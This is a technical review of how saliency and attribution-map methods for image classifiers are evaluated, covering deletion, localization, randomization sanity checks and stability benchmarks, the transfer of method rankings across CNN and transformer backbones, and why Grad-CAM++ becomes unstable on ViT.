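Suppose three groups of pixels have relevances of 5, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The map correctly ranks the first group above the other two, which adds the differences in relevance, 2 and 4. It ranks the second and third in the wrong order, which subtracts their difference, 2. Dividing by the sum of all three differences gives a coefficient of (2 + 4 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. Random maps average about zero on any backbone, a fixed reference point that deletion lacks.

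Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B. Random maps matched or beat some established methods on several of the usual removal measures, but scored near zero on Wu and colleagues' coefficient. On ImageNet, last-layer attention scored 0.18. The score rose to 0.25 when attention was combined across layers, to 0.38 when gradients were added instead, and to 0.46 with both, as in Chefer and colleagues' update. These results support weighting attention with gradients, at least on plain vision transformers.

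The coefficient still depends on arbitrary choices. ATTCAT, a method that combines attention with gradients and token features, ranks sixth of ten with $K = 5$ and second with $K = 20$. In the toy example, squaring the relevances to 25, 9 and 1 raises the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.67 without changing the order of the pixels, so capping a map or rescaling it nonlinearly can change its score. Removing a single group also misses redundant evidence. If either of two boats is enough for the prediction, removing one may change nothing, and a map that correctly marks both gets no credit. Filling with the mean colour can still cause missingness bias, although the test hides only a tenth of the image at a time. These weaknesses differ from those of deletion, so the coefficient is worth reporting alongside deletion but not instead of it.

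### Why this class and not that one

As with "boat" and "ship", a map for "sports car" need not show why the classifier preferred it to "convertible". Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, propose four measures for comparative and group questions. For a choice between two classes, they take the predicted class $A$ and the runner-up $B$ from the same group, such as cars. They compute a map of why the classifier would choose $B$ over $A$, remove its top pixels in steps of 10%, and measure the area under the gap between the two probabilities:

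$$\text{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the image without the top fraction $\alpha$ of pixels. If the map highlights the evidence for "convertible", removing those pixels should leave "sports car" with a much higher score than "convertible", so a higher value is better.

However, a map of irrelevant background would also score well, because removing background leaves a confident prediction intact. The results suggest that a map can score well without much contrast. On ImageNet with ViT-B, attention rollout, which in its standard form ignores the class, scored 14.66, while the transformer version of Grad-CAM scored 12.49. The main results don't include a random pixel order, which would show how much of each score comes from the original gap.

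The other three measures test how well a map explains why the classifier chose a sports car over other cars, why it chose a car at all, and why it chose a car over a truck. They average the falls and rises in probability over the classes in each group. For the second question, the published formula is the average fall over all the classes in the group. Class probabilities add up to at most 1, so in a group of five classes the average fall can't exceed 0.20. The reported scores run from about 26 to 47, apparently in percent, which is too high for groups of five. The software may add the falls instead of averaging them, so a tester should check the code before comparing new scores with the published ones.

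IIA, Elisha and colleagues' own method, came first on all four measures with all four backbones. It came third on CDROP, an older contrastive measure, and they take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed. But that argument assumes that IIA is better, which is what the measures are meant to test. They filled removed pixels with black and report that other fillings gave the same trends.

Ordinary deletion can test a map that explains why a classifier scores class A above class B. The target score is then the difference between the two logits, $z_A - z_B$. Removing the map's top pixels should shrink this difference faster than removing pixels in random order. A map that highlights irrelevant background would fail this test.

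## Scoring location, dependence on the model, and stability

Deletion and insertion run the classifier on damaged images. A localization score avoids this by comparing the map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The comparison works the same way on every backbone, but the outline shows where the object is, which may not be what the classifier used. For example, a classifier might recognize a boat from the water around it.

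### Measuring location

The pointing game looks only at the brightest pixel. A map scores a hit if that pixel falls inside the annotated region $R$, and a method's score is its share of hits over all images. The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map and measures how much of its total falls inside the region:

$$\text{energy} = \frac{\sum_{i\in R} S_i}{\sum_i S_i}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a region $B$ by keeping every pixel above a threshold. It then divides the area that $B$ and $R$ share by the area that they cover together:

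$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B\cap R|}{|B\cup R|}$$

In an example 4×4 map, the object fills four of the 16 cells. One object cell has the value 1.0, the other three have 0.2, and all twelve background cells have 0.4. The peak is on the object, so the map counts as a hit in the pointing game. But the object holds only 1.6 of the map's total of 6.4, which gives an energy score of 0.25. A uniform map would get the same score, because the object covers a quarter of the picture. With a threshold of 0.5 the IoU is 0.25, and with a threshold of 0.3 it falls to 0.06 because the whole background is also marked.

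A map can also fail the pointing game but have a high energy score. If the four object cells have the value 0.9, one background cell has 1.0 and the rest are zero, the peak falls outside the object but the energy score is 0.78. Adding 0.5 to every cell lowers that score to 0.44 without moving the peak, so any scaling that shifts a map's zero point also changes its energy score.

A random point hits a region with probability equal to the region's share of the image area, so large bounding boxes are easy to hit. Nishankar and colleagues found that scores in the pointing game with bounding boxes saturate on real backbones.

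### Saliency-Bench and human annotation

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembled eight annotated datasets and scored six methods on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Annotators marked regions by hand for two of the tasks, telling men from women and natural scenes from urban ones. For lung nodules, pancreatic tumours and prohibited items in security X-rays, the annotations outline or box the target itself. For pet breeds, actions and everyday objects, the benchmark uses the outline of the foreground in place of a human explanation.

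The measures can disagree completely. These are the results for ResNet-18 on the task of telling men from women, where higher is better in every column:

| Method | IoU | Pointing game | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.130 | 0.308 | 0.688 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.142 | 0.291 | 0.663 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.344 | 0.214 | 0.363 |
| Gradient times input | 0.340 | 0.291 | 0.401 |
| Occlusion | 0.130 | 0.262 | 0.679 |
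| RISE | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.845 |

Integrated Gradients has the best IoU and the worst score on both other measures. Across all eight datasets, RISE had the highest IoU on five with each network, although not the same five, and the top method differed between the networks on three. Grad-CAM had the lowest IoU on six datasets with each network, including both medical datasets, even though Zhang and colleagues describe it in their text as doing better than the other methods there.

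On ViT-B/16, they scored only the attention map. It had a higher IoU than the best ResNet-18 method on five datasets, and they describe attention as a promising alternative. But this comparison changes both the classifier and the method. Without scores for Grad-CAM or RISE on the same ViT, the higher IoU could come from either change.

A low localization score also has two possible causes. The map may be wrong, or the classifier may rely on something that nobody marked. The pancreas dataset takes its healthy scans from one source and its tumour scans from another, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this could introduce a bias. A classifier could learn to recognise the source and ignore the tumour, in which case a faithful map would score badly. (The dataset is also tiny. With 15% of 361 scans held out for testing, the gap between Grad-CAM's 0.21 and RISE's 0.25 in the pointing game amounts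 to about two scans.)

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, describe scoring maps against human expectations as a form of confirmation bias, because a task can have valid solutions that people find unintuitive. Human annotations show what a person would point to, so they are evidence about the map only if a separate test shows that the classifier also relies on that object. One such test is to cover the object and check whether the prediction score drops sharply.

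### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid this problem by measuring what the classifier uses. They built the computer-generated birds on which Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and the software can re-render any test bird with only its beak removed. They randomly removed up to five parts from the birds in half of the training images, so the training data includes birds without beaks. The drop in the logit then shows how much the beak contributed to the classifier's output, without the black squares that cause missingness bias.

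Correctness, the score described earlier for ConEx, compares these drops with the importance that the map gives each part. Completeness tests whether the marked parts are enough to keep the prediction and whether removing them changes it, with a penalty for marking irrelevant parts. Contrastivity tests whether the map moves to the right parts when the target class changes. Each cell below gives the average of the three scores, then correctness alone:

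| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.59 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
| RISE | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.54 | 0.57 / 0.51 |
| Relevance propagation (Chefer and colleagues) | not tested | not tested | 0.86 / 0.74 |

A different method scores highest on correctness on each backbone. The ranking on ResNet-50 is uncertain, because Integrated Gradients leads RISE by only 0.03 and retraining the network changed the correctness of Integrated Gradients by 0.022. Grad-CAM's drop from 0.86 on VGG16 to 0.69 on ResNet-50 is much too large for retraining to explain. A combined map therefore needs a much lower correctness score to beat Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 than on VGG16.

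On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM scored 0.48 for contrastivity, about what random maps would score. Hesse and colleagues cite Chefer and colleagues for this version of Grad-CAM, so the result may reflect the adaptation that Wall and colleagues singled out as weak rather than Grad-CAM on transformers in general.

Even for these bird images, the ground-truth importance of each part is an estimate, because removing one part at a time treats the parts as independent. This assumption fails when two parts matter only together, as the sail and hull of a boat might.

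Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the birds don't fully represent natural images, and recommend running a natural-image benchmark alongside. They tried real backgrounds and textured parts, which the networks learned to ignore, and the results hardly changed, which suggests that the cartoon look matters little. But the benchmark doesn't test shortcuts such as recognising a bird by its surroundings, because the backgrounds contain no information about the species by design. The parts are also fairly small, which puts coarse maps at a disadvantage. The finding that the ranking of methods depends on the backbone is more likely to hold for photographs than the ranking itself.

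### A network with hand-set weights

Planting evidence in images does not show which evidence a trained network uses. In one experiment in *AttributionLab*, a network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge of the image, although the planted evidence also included objects in the centre. *AttributionLab* therefore sets the network's weights by hand instead of training them.

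Their images show coloured patches on a dark grey background, and the class is the patch colour that covers the most pixels. For whole-number colour values, two small circuits do the recognising:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

The left circuit returns 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so the right one returns 1 only if $x$ is exactly $N$. A pixel has the target colour if its red, green and blue values all match, and the logit is the number of such pixels. Every patch pixel matters equally, the other colours lower the class's probability after the softmax, and the background doesn't matter.

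The test computes the share of the map's absolute values that falls on relevant pixels. The energy-based pointing game uses the same ratio, but here the region is the evidence itself. The test combines this share with a measure of how much of the evidence the map covers, and a method passes at 0.5.

Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background, although the two baselines differ by only 20 of 255 brightness levels. With the true background, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero on every background pixel. Grad-CAM passed for positive evidence after the researchers blurred that evidence to suit its coarse maps. DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by backpropagation, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong.

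The known truth can also be used to check deletion and insertion, by correlating each one's ranking of the methods with the true ranking. On the network just described, the correlation was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. The researchers then rewired the network to respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may do, and the correlation fell to 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion.

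All of these networks consist of convolutional and fully connected layers, so the results don't cover ViT or Swin. A method that incorrectly explains a network that counts colours can't be reliable on every network. A correct explanation is weaker evidence about how the method will perform on natural images, where it may still go wrong on textures and shapes.

### Randomizing the classifier

A saliency map of a broken classifier should look different from that of a working one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The parameter test replaces the network's weights with random ones in stages, from the class scores down towards the image, and compares the map with the original at each stage. The data test trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally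 trained network.

Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially as the classifier's layers were randomized. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during backpropagation, produced maps that hardly changed even when every layer was random. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier.

Guided Grad-CAM, the product of Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop, also failed the parameter test, even though one of those two methods passes it. Combining a method with Eigen-CAM or LayerCAM carries the same risk, because their maps hardly changed when the last layer was destroyed.

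For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the attributions' signs. Suppose a bright pixel of 0.9 and a dim pixel of 0.1 have gradients of 1 and 2, so their attributions are 0.9 and 0.2. After randomization, the gradients are −2 and 1, so the attributions are −1.8 and 0.1. The bright pixel still ranks first by absolute value, but it ranks second when signs are kept. On Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high while the signed correlation fell to about zero almost immediately.

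### Objections to the randomization tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the result depends on the task. A trained network and a random one may both respond to a single digit on a black background, so correct maps for the two would look alike. They therefore paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet18 to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided Backprop then marked the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one.

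Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that Guided Backprop can depend on the model. It doesn't show that the method is safe on ordinary photographs, where the 2018 failure still applies. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate methods, since plain gradients and Guided Backprop both pass on their tasks.

The measure of similarity matters as well. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined structural similarity, a common measure that compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch. One of its factors is

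$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C$ a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so they get nearly the lowest similarity possible, which the test counts as a success. Plain gradients are noisy, and part of their good result may come from that. In an occlusion test by Binder and colleagues, Guided Backprop and several kinds of relevance propagation beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the order in the randomization test.

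Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after a model's upper layers are randomized. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no set of weights above them can make the score depend on it, so the lake should be dark in both maps. Skip connections preserve even more of the original classifier. Randomizing one late layer of a ResNet-34 left the new logits clearly correlated with the old ones, so the classifier itself had changed little. The same randomization can therefore be a harsher test on a VGG than on a ResNet. In the version of their paper published in 2023, they warn against treating the randomization test as the primary criterion for choosing a method.

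The measures can give very different results for the same maps. On a VGG16 with its last three layers randomized, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found that maps from the SplitLRP method kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but their structural similarity fell to around 0.5. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the built-in map of a vision transformer kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomization, but its patch ranking became negatively correlated with the original. Smooth positive maps can easily have high cosine similarity and opposing rankings. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and exactly opposite rankings.

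*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out structural similarity but uses the rank correlation of absolute values, the choice that made Integrated Gradients look insensitive. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes averaging over noisy samples or avoiding similarity measures. Until one of these approaches becomes standard, a tester should confirm that the logits have changed, keep the signs of the attributions, and report both the rank correlation and the overlap of the top patches, along with the overlap expected by chance.

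A map that stays the same after the classifier's weights are randomized can't explain the classifier's decisions, but passing this randomization test doesn't show that a map is correct. For example, if the ranking of a perfectly faithful map is reversed so that the least important pixels come first, the new map depends on the weights exactly as much as the original. It would therefore pass the randomization test, but it would fail any deletion test.

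### Maximum sensitivity

Stability tests keep the classifier and change the image slightly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, who proposed infidelity, defined maximum sensitivity in the same paper, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). It is the largest change in the map $\phi$ that any change of size $r$ or less can cause in an image $x$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\phi(f,y) - \phi(f,x)\|$$

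Suppose a map of three patches is (0.6, 0.4, 0). One slightly noisy copy of the image gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), at a distance of 0.14, and another gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), at a distance of 0.51. The estimated sensitivity is the larger distance, 0.51. Adding copies can raise this estimate but never lower it, so a fair comparison between methods uses the same number of copies for each. The maps also need to be on the same scale, because doubling every value in a map doubles its sensitivity.

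A constant map has a sensitivity of zero because changing the image does not change the map. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* warns that lowering sensitivity may degrade a map towards this "vacuous constant explanation". Moderate smoothing need not have this effect. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging a map over nearby images lowers its sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not increase infidelity. The smoothed map describes the classifier's behaviour around the image more than at the image itself.

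### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Maximum sensitivity doesn't check whether the prediction stays the same. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (April 2026), Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare the maps of an original and an altered image only if the classifier's top class is the same for both.

A stability score partly measures the classifier unless it includes only images whose predicted class stays the same after they are altered. Suppose a method's maps have an average similarity of 0.8 when the prediction holds and 0.3 when it changes, since a faithful map should change with the prediction. On a backbone that keeps its prediction for 80% of the altered images, the unfiltered average is 0.70. On one that keeps it for 20%, the average is 0.40, although the method is equally stable on both. Filtering fixes this but leaves different images for each backbone, so a comparison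 across backbones should use only the images that pass on all of them. The filter also keeps images whose class stays the same while confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.40, a limitation that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge.

They tested four methods on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16, using about 70,000 images from ImageNet, COCO and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. The alterations were a 15° rotation, a 20-pixel shift, brighter pixels, added noise and JPEG compression. The overall score averages structural similarity, rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the overlap of the 100 highest values. The first three columns below show these components on ImageNet, and the last three the overall scores:

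| Method | Structure | Rank | Top 100 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the image. The rank score is a rescaled correlation, so Integrated Gradients' score of 0.603 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.21, and Grad-CAM's 0.966 to a correlation of 0.93. Grad-CAM came first in all twelve combinations of dataset and backbone. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that the choice of method matters more for stability than the choice of backbone.

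Part of Grad-CAM's lead probably comes from its coarse grid. A 20-pixel shift is smaller than one 32-pixel cell of a 7×7 map, but it moves a thin line in a pixel-level map entirely off its old position. The authors don't describe moving or rotating the map back before the comparison, so a faithful map that follows the object loses points. This may partly explain their finding that rotations and shifts disturb maps more than noise does.

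The ViT-B/16 maps come from applying Grad-CAM to the final transformer block. If it was applied to the block's output, the patch tokens have no gradient, so the map may be blank, and a blank map would count as very stable.

Some of their figures also conflict. The share of image pairs that pass the filter averages about 13% over the five alterations but about 35% over the three datasets, and these averages should agree. Grad-CAM's ImageNet average of 0.722 is lower than the 0.790 given for its worst backbone. The ranking of the methods is consistent enough that some errors would not change it, but the scores for individual backbones are not reliable enough to reuse.

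The COCO results also suggest that the stability ranking shows little about how well the maps explain a network's decisions. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each network's classification layer with a new one for 80 classes and did no fine-tuning, so the new layer was apparently untrained and its decisions arbitrary. The four methods still ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, where the decisions were learned.

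The centred blob from the first section would score a perfect 1 on this benchmark, well ahead of Grad-CAM. The filter removes image pairs rather than bad maps, so it can't exclude the blob. Randomizing the classifier would reveal the problem, because the blob would not change.

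## Comparing thirteen methods on eight backbones

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight backbones to test whether a ranking of methods found on a convolutional network also holds on transformers. They scored each method for localization, faithfulness, stability and sparseness (how concentrated a map is). The ranking holds only weakly, although two methods and two backbones account for most of the disagreement. Some of the published numbers look odd.

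### What the study holds fixed

Every method explains the same 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. The target is always the backbone's predicted class. Before scoring, the pipeline takes the absolute value of each map and scales it to between 0 and 1. The metrics come from Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, and use the same settings on every backbone.

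The eight backbones are ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT and two sizes of EfficientViT, B1 and B2. PVT-v2 reduces the computation in attention by downsampling the keys and values, MaxViT combines attention within local blocks with attention over a sparse grid that spans the image, MobileViT mixes convolution with attention, and EfficientViT uses linear attention. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use each backbone's final feature map, except on ViT-B/16, where they use the tokens after the first normalization in the last block. Attention rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16, so rankings across all eight backbones cover only the other eleven methods.

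These controls have limits. When two backbones predict different classes for the same photograph, their maps explain different decisions. Taking absolute values erases the difference between evidence for and against a class, which puts signed methods such as Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage. The networks are public checkpoints with roughly 9 to 88 million parameters, so the design can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size or training. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge the problem of size and draw conclusions only about the direction of failures.

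### Grad-CAM on linear attention

The study scores localization in two ways. The pointing game checks whether a map's peak falls inside the tight box around the object, and the energy score is the share of the map's total that falls inside the object's outline. A random point lands in the box 61% of the time, while a uniform map puts 18% of its energy on the object. Each cell gives the pointing-game score, then the energy score:

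| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.70 / 0.38 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
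| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.43 | 0.56 / 0.30 |

Grad-CAM hits the box on nearly every image for ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S, but does worse than the random point on EfficientViT-B2. It scores 0.70 on the smaller EfficientViT-B1.

EfficientViT produces a 7×7 feature grid, so Grad-CAM has spatial features to use. Nishankar and colleagues think that linear attention spreads information over the whole image and leaves these features too even. Over 20 images, the features' coefficient of variation across locations (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.29 on EfficientViT and 0.56 on Swin. Attention across the whole image can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-B/16 also has it and Grad-CAM still scores 0.93 there. Nishankar and colleagues also tested only one layer per backbone. Wall and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps of a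 single photograph changed drastically with the layer, so an earlier layer of EfficientViT might work better.

The low score probably doesn't mean that EfficientViT relies on the background, since SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients reach 0.92 and 0.90 on EfficientViT-B2. The faithfulness estimate, one of the study's measures of faithfulness, goes through a map 448 pixels at a time and correlates the map's values with the change in the classifier's output. Grad-CAM scores 0.114 on EfficientViT-B2, third of the eleven methods, but −0.093 on MaxViT-S, where its peak never misses the box. The estimate is noisy, but it gives no sign that Grad-CAM is more faithful on the backbones where it localizes well.

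### Boxes and outlines

The perfect scores in the pointing game are weak evidence about a map's shape. On average the box covers 59% of the image and the object only 18%, so about 70% of the area inside the boxes isn't object. When Nishankar and colleagues used the outlines instead, Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from 1.00 to 0.51, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any backbone. They computed the energy score for only six methods, all based on gradients or activations.

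VarGrad ties with Grad-CAM on two backbones by this measure and beats it on three (PVT-v2 and both EfficientViTs). Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's dominance was largely an artifact of the boxes. This is partly right, but the energy score also favours VarGrad for a reason unrelated to which pixels it highlights. VarGrad is a variance, so a pixel whose gradient fluctuates twice as much gets four times the value. If an object covers 18% of the image and a map gives every object pixel a value of 2 and every background pixel 1, the energy score is 0.31. Squaring every value raises the score to 0.47 without changing the order of the pixels. A fair comparison would first put the maps on a common scale, for instance by replacing values with ranks.

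Ties cause a separate problem in the pointing game. According to *Playing the network backward*, which also uses Quantus, a method whose map is constant within regions scores a hit if any pixel of the brightest region falls on the object. LIME produces such maps, so its scores of 0.80 to 0.94 may be too high. A blank map would always score a hit under the same rule. Nishankar and colleagues describe scoring a single brightest pixel but don't say how they broke ties.

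### How far the rankings agree

To measure transfer, Nishankar and colleagues ranked the eleven methods by pointing-game score on each backbone and computed the rank correlation for all 28 pairs of backbones. The mean correlation was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), on a scale where random rankings average 0 and identical rankings score 1.

That average combines two distinct groups of backbones, the two EfficientViTs and the other six. Recomputing the correlations from the published scores gives a mean of 0.63 among the six and a correlation of 0.67 between the two EfficientViTs. The mean between the groups is −0.02. The lowest correlation is −0.34, between Swin-B and EfficientViT-B1. Nishankar and colleagues single out ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 as the architectural extremes, but the correlation for that pair is higher, at 0.17.

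Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ cause much of the disagreement. Without them, the mean correlation over all eight backbones rises from 0.35 to about 0.60. The ranking should therefore carry over moderately well for a combination of SmoothGrad and LIME, but anyone including Grad-CAM has to check linear-attention backbones separately. Using outlines instead of boxes doesn't remove the disagreement. For the six methods with energy scores, the mean correlation is about 0.37 with outlines and 0.28 with boxes.

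### What eight backbones can prove

Nishankar and colleagues also tested whether the methods differ at all, with a procedure that Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends for comparing classifiers. The Friedman test ranks $k$ methods within each of $N$ blocks and checks whether the average ranks $R_j$ differ more than chance would allow:

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

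Here the blocks are the backbones, so $N$ is 8 and $k$ is 11. The number of images doesn't enter the formula.

A significant result means that the methods' ranks agree across backbones more than chance would produce, which is much less than transfer requires. Apart from small effects of ties, the statistic determines the mean rank correlation between backbones:

$$\bar r = \frac{\chi^2_F/(k-1) - 1}{N-1}$$

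For the pointing game, $\chi^2_F$ is 34.6, which gives (3.46 − 1)/7 = 0.35, the figure reported above. The same formula shows how well the rankings transfer on the other measures. The p-values include a correction for testing five measures:

| Measure | Friedman statistic | Corrected p-value | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 61.6 | below 0.0001 | 0.74 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 36.8 | 0.0003 | 0.38 |
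| Pointing game | 34.6 | 0.0007 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 22.9 | 0.055 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 8.6 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

Sparseness results transfer best across backbones, but they depend heavily on resolution. On every backbone, LIME, which assigns one value to each image region, produces sparser maps than methods that score every pixel. Neither faithfulness measure transfers well, which matters most to anyone who wants to know what the classifier used.

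The faithfulness estimate narrowly misses significance, and Nishankar and colleagues sensibly treat it as inconclusive. Demšar notes that the Friedman test is too conservative and recommends a corrected statistic,

$$F_F = \frac{(N-1)\chi^2_F}{N(k-1)-\chi^2_F}$$

The test statistic for the faithfulness estimate is 2.81, above the value of about 2.59 needed for significance after correcting for five measures. The methods probably differ on this measure, but the mean correlation between backbones is only 0.18, so method rankings carry over only weakly from one backbone to another.

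After a significant Friedman test, the Nemenyi test compares pairs of methods. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

$$\mathrm{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

With $q \approx 3.22$ for eleven methods at the 5% level, the critical difference is 5.34 ranks. SmoothGrad has the best average rank in the pointing game (2.94), but it is significantly better than only plain gradients (9.00) and gradient times input (9.50). Its leads over Grad-CAM (4.06) and Grad-CAM++ (5.44) are not significant. Detecting a difference of two ranks among eleven methods would take 57 backbones.

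The Nemenyi test also tends to miss real differences when there are few blocks, as *MARS* (2026) points out. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) notes that adding or removing one method can change whether two others differ significantly, and that the test ignores the size of differences. Grad-CAM's fall to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 therefore counts only as a last place, just as a loss by 0.01 would. The two EfficientViTs are also closely related, so the study has fewer than eight independent blocks.

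These tests can mislead someone checking a combined map. Suppose the combined map ranks first on all eight backbones, its stronger component second and its weaker component third. Demšar gives a less strict version of the test for comparing one new method with existing ones, and its critical difference for three methods and eight backbones is 1.12. The combined map's average rank is only 1.00 better than its stronger component's, so the difference is not significant under this test. It is significant under a simple sign test, which counts wins.

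*Playing the network backward* compares methods with paired tests on 565 images. These tests can show that one method beats another on ViT-B/16, but adding more images cannot show that the lead would hold on another backbone.

### Why Grad-CAM++ breaks on ViT-B/16

Grad-CAM++ nearly matches Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, but on ViT-B/16 it scores 0.49 in the pointing game, lower than a randomly chosen point would score. Its maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly, rises from 0.19 to 17.18.

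The cause lies in how it weights gradients. Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier formula by the squared gradient, as Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, do, gives

$$a^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij}\sum_{u,v}A^k_{uv}}$$

Usually the second term in the denominator of the Grad-CAM++ weight is small, so the weight is about 0.5 and the method is almost the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. But if the gradient times the summed features is close to −2, the denominator approaches zero and the weight becomes very large in magnitude. On 10,000 images with VGG16, Lerma and Lucas found weights as extreme as −1,398,101 and 559,241.

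This doesn't affect VGG16's maps because its features pass through a ReLU and can't be negative. The product can only reach −2 if the gradient is negative, and Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients. A transformer's normalized tokens can be negative, so the product can reach −2 even when the gradient is positive. If the gradient is 0.02 and the features sum to −99, the denominator is 0.02, the weight is 50, and this location adds 1.0 to the channel's total instead of the usual 0.01. If noise then shifts the sum by 2%, to −101, the denominator becomes −0.02 and the largest contribution changes from 1.0 to −1.0.

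Nishankar and colleagues also attribute Grad-CAM++'s instability to the denominator, but they argue that global attention adds many third-derivative terms that can cancel the second derivative, while local attention adds only a few. This explanation doesn't fit the formula well, because the sum in the denominator runs over features, not over derivatives at different locations. Lerma and Lucas also note that implementations use powers of the first gradient instead of computing higher derivatives. PVT-v2 is another counterexample, because its downsampled keys cover the whole image, yet Grad-CAM++ is as stable there as Grad-CAM.

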